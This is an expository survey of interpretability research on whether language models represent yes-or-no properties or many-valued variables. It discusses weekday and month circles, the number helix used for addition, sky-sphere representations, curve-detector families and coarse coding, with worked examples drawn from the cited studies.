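# Do Neural Networks Represent Properties or Variables? Features, Manifolds and Encoded Quantities

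## Activations, directions and variables: what is in dispute

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, so a network may correctly answer that the day after Tuesday is Wednesday without its makers knowing how. To explain that answer, researchers have to say what the network's internal states represent, which requires some view of what the units of representation are. For several years, they usually took the unit to be a property that is either present or absent, such as a text being in Arabic or a question being about the Eiffel Tower. More recent work suggests that networks also represent variables, such as the day of the week or the temperature, which take one value out of a range. Researchers disagree about whether that difference is real and,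 if it is, which description is basic.

### What a network holds, and how researchers look at it

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token position, called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, the list has 768 numbers, so one can picture it as a point, or an arrow from zero, in 768-dimensional space. When the model processes the sentence "On Monday, she missed her train", it has one such arrow at the word "Monday" after every layer.

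*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the activation after a layer equals the activation before it plus whatever that layer's components contribute. This running total is called the residual stream. Attention components mostly move information between token positions, and the other components, MLPs, transform it at a single position. An early layer can add a vector that marks the day as Monday, and a much later layer can still detect it.

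If the stream is a sum, it makes sense to look for meaningful terms in the sum. The best-known example comes from older models of word meaning, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this into a general picture. Each feature has a fixed direction φ, each input gives it a strength α, and the activation h is approximately

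h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

with most of the strengths at zero for any given input. An Arabic sentence about Monday would have a large α for "Arabic", a large α for "Monday", and nothing for "French". This is the linear representation hypothesis. There can be far more terms than dimensions, because a space of many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost, though not exactly, perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues named this superposition and produced it in small artificial networks.

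The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts have directions of this kind, and the strong version is that all concepts are best represented this way. Barez and colleagues consider the weak version well supported and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Their definition of a feature is looser than the 2022 one and covers any geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curve, that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

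To find directions without knowing in advance what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It might rewrite the activation at "Monday" as 0.9 times a direction that tends to fire on mentions of Monday, plus 0.3 times another that fires on the openings of anecdotes. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once. The SAE's design therefore fixes the form of its output, a short list of directions, before training begins.

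When researchers know what they are looking for, they can train a probe, a simple model that predicts a label from activations, such as which day a sentence mentions. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it or what shape it has. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. A straight-line fit to the activations predicts the number of characters so far in a line of text almost perfectly (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect), but the model does not represent the count along a straight line.

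To test whether a network uses what a probe finds, researchers intervene by changing an activation mid-run and observing the output. For example, they can ask a model "What day is two days after Monday?" and replace the activation at "Monday" with the Thursday centroid, which is the average activation over many sentences about Thursday. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Saturday, later layers were relying on what the researchers replaced. Steering is an intervention that moves the activation along a chosen line or curve, such as from Monday towards Tuesday in small steps.

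### One weekday, two descriptions

We can describe a model's state for the day of the week as seven properties, Monday through Sunday, each with its own direction and each on or off, or as a single variable with seven values. Every sentence about Monday fits both descriptions, so it takes some work to see where they differ.

If a network represents the day of the week as seven properties, each on or off, there are 128 possible combinations, and only seven have exactly one day on. This format allows the other 121, so if Monday and Thursday are never on at the same position, the explanation must lie in the text or in the training. If the network represents the day as a single variable, Monday and Thursday cannot occur together, because a variable has only one value at a time.

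Suppose the seven days sit evenly around a flat circle centred on zero, about 51 degrees apart, which is roughly the arrangement that several groups have reported. Adding the Monday arrow to the Thursday arrow gives a short arrow pointing midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Adding Tuesday to Wednesday gives a longer arrow pointing the same way. A circle is therefore poorly suited to storing two days at once, because the direction of the sum doesn't identify which two were added. If the days had seven perpendicular directions instead, both could be read from the sum.

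Suppose we move an activation halfway from Monday to Tuesday. On the seven-property description, it then holds a half-strength Monday and a half-strength Tuesday. This could mean that the text concerns both days a little, or it could mean nothing, if both strengths are too low for later layers to respond to. On the one-variable description, the halfway point stands for either an intermediate value (midnight, perhaps) or no value at all. A picture of a smooth ring cannot show which of these interpretations is right. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) points out that researchers observe a finite set of activations and fit a curve through them, so everything between the observed points is interpolation.

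The simplest way for a later layer to read the day is to take a weighted sum of the activation's entries and apply a threshold. If a is the vector that a feature adds to the activation and b is the vector of weights that a later layer uses to read it, the reading for Monday is Monday's strength times b(Monday)·a(Monday), plus a stray contribution b(Monday)·a(other) for every other active feature. The stray terms have to be small, and the more features are active at once, the smaller each has to be. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of the number of simultaneously active features if the reading is linear, but only in proportion to that number if any decoding method is allowed. In both cases the total number of features can be exponentially large compared with the number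 of dimensions. So a network might store features by adding vectors even when a simple weighted sum can't recover them.

If the seven days have perpendicular directions, a unit aimed at one day does not respond to the others, and a single unit in a later layer can pick out Monday, the weekend, or an arbitrary set such as "Tuesday or Friday". On the flat circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so a unit aimed at Monday responds to Tuesday and Sunday at 62 per cent of full strength, the cosine of that angle. With only one day present, a threshold of 80 per cent still isolates Monday. But a single threshold can only select an unbroken run of days, so the unit can pick out "Saturday or Sunday" but not "Tuesday or Friday".

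The difference between the seven-property and one-variable descriptions does not quite match the difference between perpendicular directions and circles. A variable with seven values could be represented by seven perpendicular directions, one for each value. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises earlier work on this possibility, reporting that a contrast such as male and female corresponds to a direction, while a category with several members typically corresponds to a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions), with one member at each corner. If the days of the week were at such corners, and no two ever occurred together, the activations alone would not be enough to distinguish the two descriptions.

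*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as with "breed of dog" when each breed has its own direction. By this definition, weekdays at the corners of a simplex would count as separate features because only one applies at a time. One could object that the values of a single variable are also expected to exclude one another. The definition therefore favours properties over variables without an argument for doing so.

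### Many-valued and continuous are different things

A network can represent more than a yes or a no without representing something continuous, though people who discuss weekday circles often move from the first claim to the second. Weekday and temperature both have many values, but weekday is discrete, with seven days and none between Monday and Tuesday, while temperature is continuous, with a third value between any two. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) plots both in the same model, alongside age and colour, and in each case the points lie along a curved shape. A variable that is continuous in the world may not be continuous in a text model, which receives temperature only as words and numerals.

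Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, keep the two claims apart by defining a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. A feature with only one value can only be present or absent, while a feature whose values form an interval or a circle is continuous. Each feature adds a term ρv to the activation, where the number ρ measures how strongly the feature is present and the unit vector v encodes its value. Modell and colleagues assume that values and vectors match one to one and continuously, and derive that the vectors form a set with the same topology as the values. An interval therefore gives a curve, and seven separate values give seven separate points rather than a ring.

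Their notation also helps distinguish a property that varies in strength from a variable. A property feature can be stronger or weaker, as when a text is partly in Arabic, but that does not make it a variable in the relevant sense, because ρ varies while v stays fixed. A variable also does not need several dimensions, since a network could in principle store a temperature as a position along a single line.

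### Counting dimensions

In this literature, a manifold is a low-dimensional curve or surface on or near which activations lie. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, a review about brains, distinguish two ways to count its dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to locate a point on the manifold, and the embedding dimension is the number of dimensions the manifold spans in the surrounding space. A flat circle has intrinsic dimension one, since an angle locates every point, and embedding dimension two. If the circle is warped out of its plane, its embedding dimension rises to three or more, but its intrinsic dimension is still one. A helix, the coil of points (cos t, sin t, t), has intrinsic dimension one, since t locates every point, and embedding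 dimension three.

To estimate the embedding dimension, researchers commonly use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the next such direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Two directions may account for most of the variation among the seven weekday centroids, and a plot of those two shows the ring. The number of directions counted depends on a cut-off, often 80 per cent of the variance. A two-dimensional plot can also mislead. Modell and colleagues replotted weekday and month circles in three dimensions and found that the points also weave up and down along the third.

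That extra bending may be useful. If a value z between 0 and 1 lies along a gentle arc, a weighted sum can recover z. If later layers need z², or a more complicated polynomial of degree p, a weighted sum can produce that too, as long as the curve winds through p + 2 dimensions in the right way. This fits Jazayeri and Ostojic's proposal that intrinsic dimension reflects which information a system holds and embedding dimension reflects how the system processes it. Strictly, though, the seven weekday points have intrinsic dimension zero, and the figure of one describes the curve drawn through them.

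### Two senses of "linear"

Whether a weekday circle refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means, and the 2022 definition was unclear about this. Chris Olah, who co-wrote that definition, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, so that each has a single direction. The second is that features combine by adding their vectors, and that a feature becomes more intense when its vector is scaled up. Olah proposed using "linear" only for the second claim.

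A circle representing the days of the week can pass the arithmetical test if its centre is at zero, the angle gives the day, and the distance from the centre gives the intensity. Doubling the Monday vector then increases the intensity without changing the day. If the plane of the circle is nearly perpendicular to the direction for "Arabic text", adding the two vectors disturbs neither. The feature is therefore linear in Olah's sense, even though it is curved and two-dimensional.

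The test is harder to pass for a quantity stored along a straight line through zero. If the vector for 40 degrees is the vector for 20 degrees at twice the length, then scaling changes the temperature, leaving nothing to express how strongly temperature is present. Olah concludes that, in general, a change in value must be a change in angle.

He also thought the arithmetic mattered much more than the number of dimensions. Most interpretability work can adapt if some features turn out to have several dimensions, but researchers must start again if vectors do not add and scale in this way. Engels and colleagues, whose paper had prompted the discussion, came to agree on the terms. They reject the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, but not the claim that activations are sums of a few features. They call their weekday circle linear because it lies within a flat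 subspace, and non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

### Candidates for the basic unit

Researchers can therefore agree that an activation is a sum and still disagree about its terms. On one view, the terms are the individual points on the circle, so Monday is one feature, Tuesday is another, and the circle is only the way these features happen to be arranged.

Bhalla and colleagues propose that interpretability should treat geometric objects, which they call manifolds, as its basic units. They write the activation as a sum of points drawn from several manifolds. The ordinary one-direction feature is the special case in which the manifold is a ray. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

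A defender of the variable also regards the shape as secondary. On this view, the network represents the day of the week, and a ring, a simplex or a crooked loop are just different ways to encode it. Modell and colleagues' definition is closer to this view, because they specify the set of values first and address geometry afterwards.

On the remaining view, there may be no single basic unit. Gurnee and colleagues describe their model's character count both as a family of discrete features, where the count depends on which features are active and how strongly, and as a position along one curve. They treat these descriptions as complementary views of the same object, but claim such an equivalence only for some cases.

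## Circles for weekdays and months, helices for numbers

Before 2024, researchers had already found circles in the activations of small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock face. Those networks might well have learned circles because their task was circular. Variables became a serious candidate for what neural networks represent when two overlapping teams at MIT studied language models trained on ordinary text. They reported circles for weekdays and months in 2024 and a helix for numbers in 2025.

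### Circles in a dictionary of directions

Engels and colleagues argued that an SAE can help find circles, even though it can only describe an activation as a list of single directions. Two directions could in principle rebuild every point on a circle, but both would have to be active at nearly every point, and training penalises that. A large SAE does better by learning many directions that fan out around the circle and using only a few of them for any one point. Neighbouring directions are similar, so a program that groups similar directions should collect them all into one cluster. On artificial data, the method recovered two circles lying in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space.

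For GPT-2 Small, they took the roughly 25,000 directions that an existing SAE had learned at layer 7, sorted them into 1,000 clusters, and inspected about 500 of these by eye. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations using only the directions in it and plotted the result with PCA. One cluster gave the weekdays in calendar order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually showed up in the second and third principal components, because the first tracked how strongly the feature was present. The shape is therefore closer to a cone, with intensity as the distance from the centre.

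Engels and colleagues used a simpler grouping method for Mistral 7B because its dictionary at layer 8 had 65,536 directions. They linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, cut the weak links, and treated each group that remained connected as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters and again found ones for weekdays and months. In plots of these clusters, "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

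That is a small yield from about 2,500 inspected clusters. The researchers could not tell whether multidimensional features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions and so don't show up in a flat plot, or whether the clustering misses them. On formal tests of whether a shape splits into simpler features, the weekday, month and year clusters in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

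### Moving Monday around the circle

A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Engels and colleagues looked for a task that might depend on it. They used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days give 49 problems, and twelve months with durations of one to twelve give 144. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday problems and 125 of the month problems correctly. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has circles for both weekdays and months but answered only 8 and 10, about what random guessing would achieve, so having the circles is not enough to do the arithmetic.

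To locate the circle in the two larger models, they took the activations at the starting day, reduced them to their top five principal components, and trained a linear probe. If α numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the probe's target was the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)),

which is (1, 0) for Monday and about (−0.90, 0.43) for Thursday. For months, 12 replaces 7.

They then intervened on the circle alone. For "Two days from Monday is", for example, they replaced Monday's point on the circle with Thursday's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, to remove any other information about Monday. They tried the six other days for each weekday problem (294 interventions) and the eleven other months for each month problem (1,584 interventions), and measured how far the model's scores shifted from the old answer to the new one.

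In early layers, changing these two coordinates had almost the same effect as replacing all 4,096 entries of the activation with those from a prompt about the new day or month. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the final token, so changes at the original position in later layers come too late. Changing the circle also usually worked better than swapping all five principal components. But that comparison favours the circle, because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation in place, including any other information about Monday.

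The probe could have imposed a ring, since a ring was its training target. The SAE clusters provide a check, because the clustering used no weekday labels. When Engels and colleagues intervened in the SAE plane for layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's logit (the raw score a model assigns to a possible next token) exceeded the old answer's by 2.01 on average, against 2.58 for a probe trained directly on that layer. The SAE plane was the more robust of the two, because when used two layers earlier it still gave a lead of 2.32, while the directly trained probe had no useful effect.

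They also set activations to values that no ordinary prompt would produce. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they swept over a grid of angles and distances from the circle's centre, out to twice its radius, and recorded which day the model ranked first. They concluded that the angle encodes the day, as Olah's account of linearity requires.

These experiments show that the weekday plane has a causal role, but they are also consistent with seven separate weekday features, because seven points in one plane would support the same swaps. The grid experiment doesn't rule this out either. The model must choose among seven names, so a map of its top choices will divide into regions whether or not it treats the angle as continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, but Gupta and colleagues retested this and concluded that the model has seven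 discrete states arranged in a circle.

It is also unclear how the model gets from the starting day to the answer. At the final token, Mistral 7B's top principal components show no circle. But after Engels and colleagues subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day alone or from the duration alone, the remainder at layer 25 formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. They took this as a hint that the model computes by rotation. Some of its mistakes fit poorly with that idea. It failed all seven problems of the form "Seven days from Monday", even though a full turn would return the starting day, but got eleven of the twelve equivalent month problems right. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later found that Llama-3.1-8B handles "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition, reaching 14 before it converts the sum to February.

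### A helix for numbers

Weekdays repeat, so a closed ring suits them. Numbers also repeat in some respects (every tenth number ends in 7), but they keep growing. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters. They fed it the whole numbers from 0 to 360 and examined the activations after its first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into repeating waves, showed strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component also rose in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99, then jumped at 100.

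They combined the two patterns in one formula. The activation for a number a is approximately

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

with periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted to the data, turns these nine quantities into directions in activation space. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix. With four periods, each number has a place on four circles at once. The number 27 is odd on the circle of period 2, at position 2 on the circle of period 5, at 7 on the circle of period 10, and at 27 on the circle of period 100. The curve's intrinsic dimension is still one, but its embedding dimension can be as high as eight if we count only whole numbers, for which the sine of period 2 is always zero.

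Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. They included 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The wave of period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, so they treated the Fourier analysis as preliminary and relied on interventions to show which periods matter.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of these correctly, respectively. At each layer, they reduced the activations at the first number to 100 principal components, used linear regression to find the helix's coefficients, and converted the result back to the full activation space.

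Suppose GPT-J is computing 12 + 34 and we replace its activation at "12" with the one the helix formula predicts for 27. If the fit keeps the information the model uses to add, the score for 61 should rise. Averaged over such cases at the best layer, substituting the real activation for the new number raises the score for the new sum by 8.34 points, and substituting the helix fit raises it by 7.21. A nine-component PCA raises it by 6.13 and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. The helix's four circles without its linear term raise it by 6.83, so the linear term adds little here.

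The helix has nine coefficients per direction, which could in principle fit noise. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, it had no causal effect, and one fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still beat PCA on the remaining 20 per cent. They also fitted the circle of period 100 without any number ending in 3, and the missing numbers landed roughly where they belonged, with 93 between 89 and 95. They call this continuity. It shows that the ordering extends to whole numbers left out of the fit, but not whether the model uses the point halfway between 93 and 94.

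The helix also doesn't capture everything GPT-J stores about a number. It beat PCA on subtracting 23 and finding the remainder after dividing by 2, but did worse on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0 for x. Solving that equation only requires the model to repeat the number, so even repeating a number depends on information the helix leaves out.

The interventions on the helix are much stronger evidence than the periodic waves in the Fourier plot that suggested it. Fu, Zhou and colleagues found in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) that Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in every kind of language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10, but a linear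 probe recovered a number's last digit from its embeddings no better than chance, while the same probe did well on the transformer.

### Addition as rotation

If a network represents numbers as angles, it can add them by rotating. In 2023, researchers proposed that one-layer transformers trained on modular addition use this method, called the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that large language models use a form of it for ordinary addition.

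Take 27 + 34 on the circle of period 10, where each unit is 36 degrees. After we remove whole turns, 27 sits at 252 degrees and 34 at 144 degrees. The model holds the cosines and sines of these angles, about (−0.309, −0.951) for 27 and (−0.809, 0.588) for 34, and needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle. If a and b now stand for the two angles, a standard identity gives the cosine:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
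= (−0.309)(−0.809) − (−0.951)(0.588)
≈ 0.250 + 0.559 = 0.809.

The matching identity, sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b, gives about 0.588. The point (0.809, 0.588) lies at 36 degrees, one step around the circle, so the last digit of the answer is 1. The same procedure on the circle of period 100 adds 97.2 degrees to 122.4 degrees and gives 219.6 degrees, which is the position of both 61 and 161. All four periods divide evenly into 100, so 61 and 161 coincide on every circle, and the linear term or something outside the formula has to distinguish them.

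Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well addition would work along a straight line, which would seem much simpler. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. But when they added pairs of points along this line, fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 came out closest to the right answer, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80 per cent of them right. Small errors in position are enough to turn 61 into 60 or 62. On the circle of period 2, 60 and 62 lie on the opposite side from 61, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses several periods to guard against such errors.

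Kantamneni and Tegmark's most detailed evidence for the algorithm comes from GPT-J. Twenty of its 448 attention heads account for about 84 per cent of the heads' effect on the answer. Eleven of these mainly move the helices for the two numbers to the final token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for possible answers. At some layers, a helix in a + b with nine parameters reproduced the final token's causal effect better than a 27-dimensional PCA. About one per cent of the neurons are enough for the model to solve 80 per cent of the prompts, and their inputs rise and fall with the periods expected from the helices. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of its performance.

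They could not find the multiplication. They know what enters and leaves the MLPs in layers 14 to 18, but not how these layers turn the input into the output, and the trigonometric identity is their hypothesis about that step. Some one-layer transformers use a different method, nicknamed Pizza, which also starts from circles. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker causal effect than in the other two models, which may mean that the model combines several methods. Models that split numbers into separate digits need a further step to combine the digits.

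When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these errors arise in the last stage, when layers read the answer from the helix, because those layers raise the scores of numbers at intervals of 10. They found that answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, so a failure to carry does not seem to be the cause.

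Feucht and colleagues have since narrowed the gap in Llama-3.1-8B. They found 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose removal cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent. The neurons form groups, each of which computes the sum for one period. Llama's MLPs, unlike GPT-J's, multiply two separately computed numbers inside each neuron. For questions about hours, weekdays and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one factor from the starting value and the other from the amount to add, which gives the kind of product the identity requires. For plain sums, all 28 mix the two inputs in both factors, so they match the identity less closely. These results are not direct evidence about GPT-J.

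### A sphere for the night sky

A weekday or a number needs only one coordinate, but a star's position in the sky needs two, like latitude and longitude on Earth. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for representations of these positions in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They inserted the names of 85 bright stars, 88 constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Crab Nebula, into 25 prompts like "stargazers spot X right beside". None of the prompts mentioned coordinates.

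At each layer, Berdnikov and Liokumovich took the top few principal components at the last token and fitted a linear map to the objects' true places on a unit sphere in three dimensions. To test the map on an object, they fitted it to the other objects and predicted the position of the one left out. In six of the seven models, the predictions at the best layers captured 65 to 85 per cent of the variance, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, and they have no explanation for it.

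A linear fit to a sphere could also succeed if the models represented the stars on a flat chart, because the two share much of their structure. But a flat chart has an edge, and neighbouring stars on either side of it end up far apart on the chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of that separation in the distances between activations. They also found that distance from the centre of the sphere did not reliably track how far away a star is, which counts against a three-dimensional map of space.

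Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) reanalysed the activations in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* and disputed the shape. In five of the seven models, they found the three coordinates of a plain sphere, five more that vary twice as fast across the sky, and seven that vary faster still. These functions, called spherical harmonics, are the sphere's equivalent of waves of different periods on a circle. The surface is still intrinsically two-dimensional, but it bends through many more than three dimensions, much as the number helix combines several circles. Storan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how often the names occur together in text.

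The sphere's role in the models is less clear than that of the weekday circle or the number helix, because Berdnikov and Liokumovich decoded positions but did not intervene on them. With generic prompts, such as questions about a star's temperature or age, the signal almost vanished from the leading components. When asked directly for coordinates, the reasoning models among the seven placed most of the stars, nebulae, galaxies and clusters to within one degree, far more precisely than anyone could decode their positions from the sphere.

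## The view that features are yes-or-no properties

Someone who takes properties to be basic can accept the results of every experiment on weekday circles and number helices. On this view, Monday and Tuesday are separate features that sit next to each other on a circle because they are related. Some of the best evidence for the view comes from image-recognition networks, where researchers found a ring of separate detectors several years before anyone reported weekday circles in language models.

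### Families of detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons that respond to curved lines in one layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each neuron fires most for curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, and as one neuron stops firing, another starts. Artificial drawings of curves drove these neurons as high as 24 standard deviations above their average, while colour, brightness and texture made little difference. Orientation varies continuously around a circle, but the network covers it with a family of separate detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes another such family, whose members respond to boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, each over its own range of orientations.

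Olah and Josh Batson, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, pointed out that a network could represent the angle of a curve with one neuron, or its sine and cosine with two. To study why networks use families of neurons instead, they trained a small network on many features spaced evenly around a circle. Each data point had a random angle θ and strength m. The feature at angle φ took the value m·cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if φ was close to θ, and zero otherwise, so the length ℓ set how finely the network had to distinguish angles. They reported that discrete units emerged from this continuous arrangement, and wondered whether such "emergent discretization" is what researchers mean by features. They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the units at the smallest ℓ came from a failure of training.

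The ten curve neurons leave gaps at some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same network and found more curve detectors that fill several of those gaps. One neuron had puzzled earlier researchers because it fires for curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it into a detector for each orientation and a leftover detector for both. The leftover detector weakened as Gorton raised the penalty on using many directions.

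The practical case for the property view is that learning a dictionary can turn up properties nobody thought to look for. Gorton chose a part of the network where curve detectors were known to cluster, but gave the SAE no information about orientation. By contrast, Kantamneni and Tegmark had to choose the periods of their number helix, and a researcher has to think of weekdays before training a probe for them. Even Engels and colleagues, who were looking for circles, found them by learning a dictionary first. However, an SAE can return only single directions, so it would fill the gaps between orientations with more detectors whether the network treats orientation as many properties or as one variable.

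### A ray for every point

Curve detectors are neurons, whereas the weekday circle lies in the residual stream, where no neuron stands for Monday. An argument in Olah's 2024 note for Anthropic extends the property view to such cases. Scaling any point on the circle up or down traces out a ray from zero. If the representation is linear in Olah's sense, the meaning stays the same along that ray, so the point for Monday still represents Monday however far it is scaled. Each ray therefore behaves like a one-dimensional feature, and the circle is "something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features".

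Experiments with single directions can succeed even if the network stores its values on curves. Someone who trains a probe for one chosen property, such as whether a sentence mentions Monday, will find a direction for it either way. Successful probes are therefore evidence that features add and scale, but not that each feature has only one dimension.

Olah also saw a problem with counting rays as features, because no ray is privileged. On a flat circle, the ray ten degrees past Monday is as good as Monday's own. We also don't need one ray per day. If Monday lies along one axis and a second axis is at right angles to it, Tuesday is 0.62 of the first plus 0.78 of the second. The circle then contains two features, or seven, or infinitely many, depending on which rays we count. Olah thought a multidimensional feature could probably always be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones,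 but that it was more natural to call it a single feature if the points in between carry meaning, for example if midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

A defender of the property view therefore needs something that singles out particular rays. InceptionV1's architecture does this because its activation function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues explain that word embeddings have no such special axes. One can apply any invertible linear map to the embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a network that behaves identically with different axes. Much the same is true of the residual stream. A defender might instead use the text to single out the rays. English has seven names for days, so the seven rays in use would be the features. That is a reasonable answer for weekdays and months, but not for temperature or the orientation of a curve, where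 no short list of values stands out.

Simplicity might also decide the matter. In Anthropic's May 2023 update, Trenton Bricken and colleagues suggested defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. A factorisation consists of a dictionary and a table of how strongly each entry is active on each input, and it is simpler when the two take less information to write down. A larger dictionary takes more information, but it can make the table sparser. On artificial data compressed into 32 dimensions, the best trade-off between information and error came when the dictionary had the true number of features. Bricken and colleagues said that the same pattern in real activations would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. However, it's hard to see what the true number would be for a continuous ring.

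### Coarse coding

The idea of covering a continuous range with a family of detectors is much older than SAEs. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, asked how many on/off units a network needs to encode a continuous quantity to a given accuracy. They showed that using large, overlapping ranges, which they called coarse coding, can take fewer units than the obvious scheme of giving each unit its own small range.

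Suppose the quantity is the position of a dot on a plane. Each unit has a large circle on the plane and is active whenever the dot is inside it. From one active unit, we can infer only that the dot is somewhere in that unit's circle. If eight units are active, the dot must be in the small patch where all eight circles overlap, and the inactive units narrow down its position further.

Hinton and colleagues define accuracy as the number of different on/off patterns that occur as the dot moves a standard distance in a straight line. The pattern changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, which happens twice for every zone it passes through. It passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius, r, of its path. Those centres occupy a strip of width 2r, so if n centres are scattered evenly over the plane, the number of zones crossed grows in proportion to both n and r. The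 accuracy a is therefore

a ∝ n·r.

Suppose 1,000 units cover a square with sides of length 1, and the dot moves straight across the middle. If r is 0.05, the strip contains about 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 centres, and the pattern changes about 200 times, ignoring edge effects. If r is 0.1, it changes about 400 times. If each unit instead had its own small square with no overlap, the grid would be about 32 by 32, and the dot would produce only about 32 patterns. Wider zones therefore make the whole set more accurate, even though each unit is less specific.

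In a space of k dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder whose cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so

a ∝ n·r^(k−1).

With six dimensions, the exponent on the radius is five, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. With one dimension, the exponent is zero and the radius has no effect. Suppose 50 units cover temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees. If we lay their ranges end to end, two degrees each, we get 50 patterns. If a new range still starts every two degrees but each covers three, the pattern changes about once per degree, which gives roughly 100 patterns. Ranges of seven degrees also give roughly 100. The number of patterns doubles because neighbouring ranges no longer share their end points, and widening the ranges further adds no more.

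Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* states that coarse coding does not help in one dimension and illustrates why with a simple example, in which three staggered grids with cells three times as wide replace a fine grid. On a plane, each coarse grid needs a ninth as many units as the fine grid, so the three together need a third as many. But along a line, each coarse grid needs a third as many units, so the three together need as many as the fine grid.

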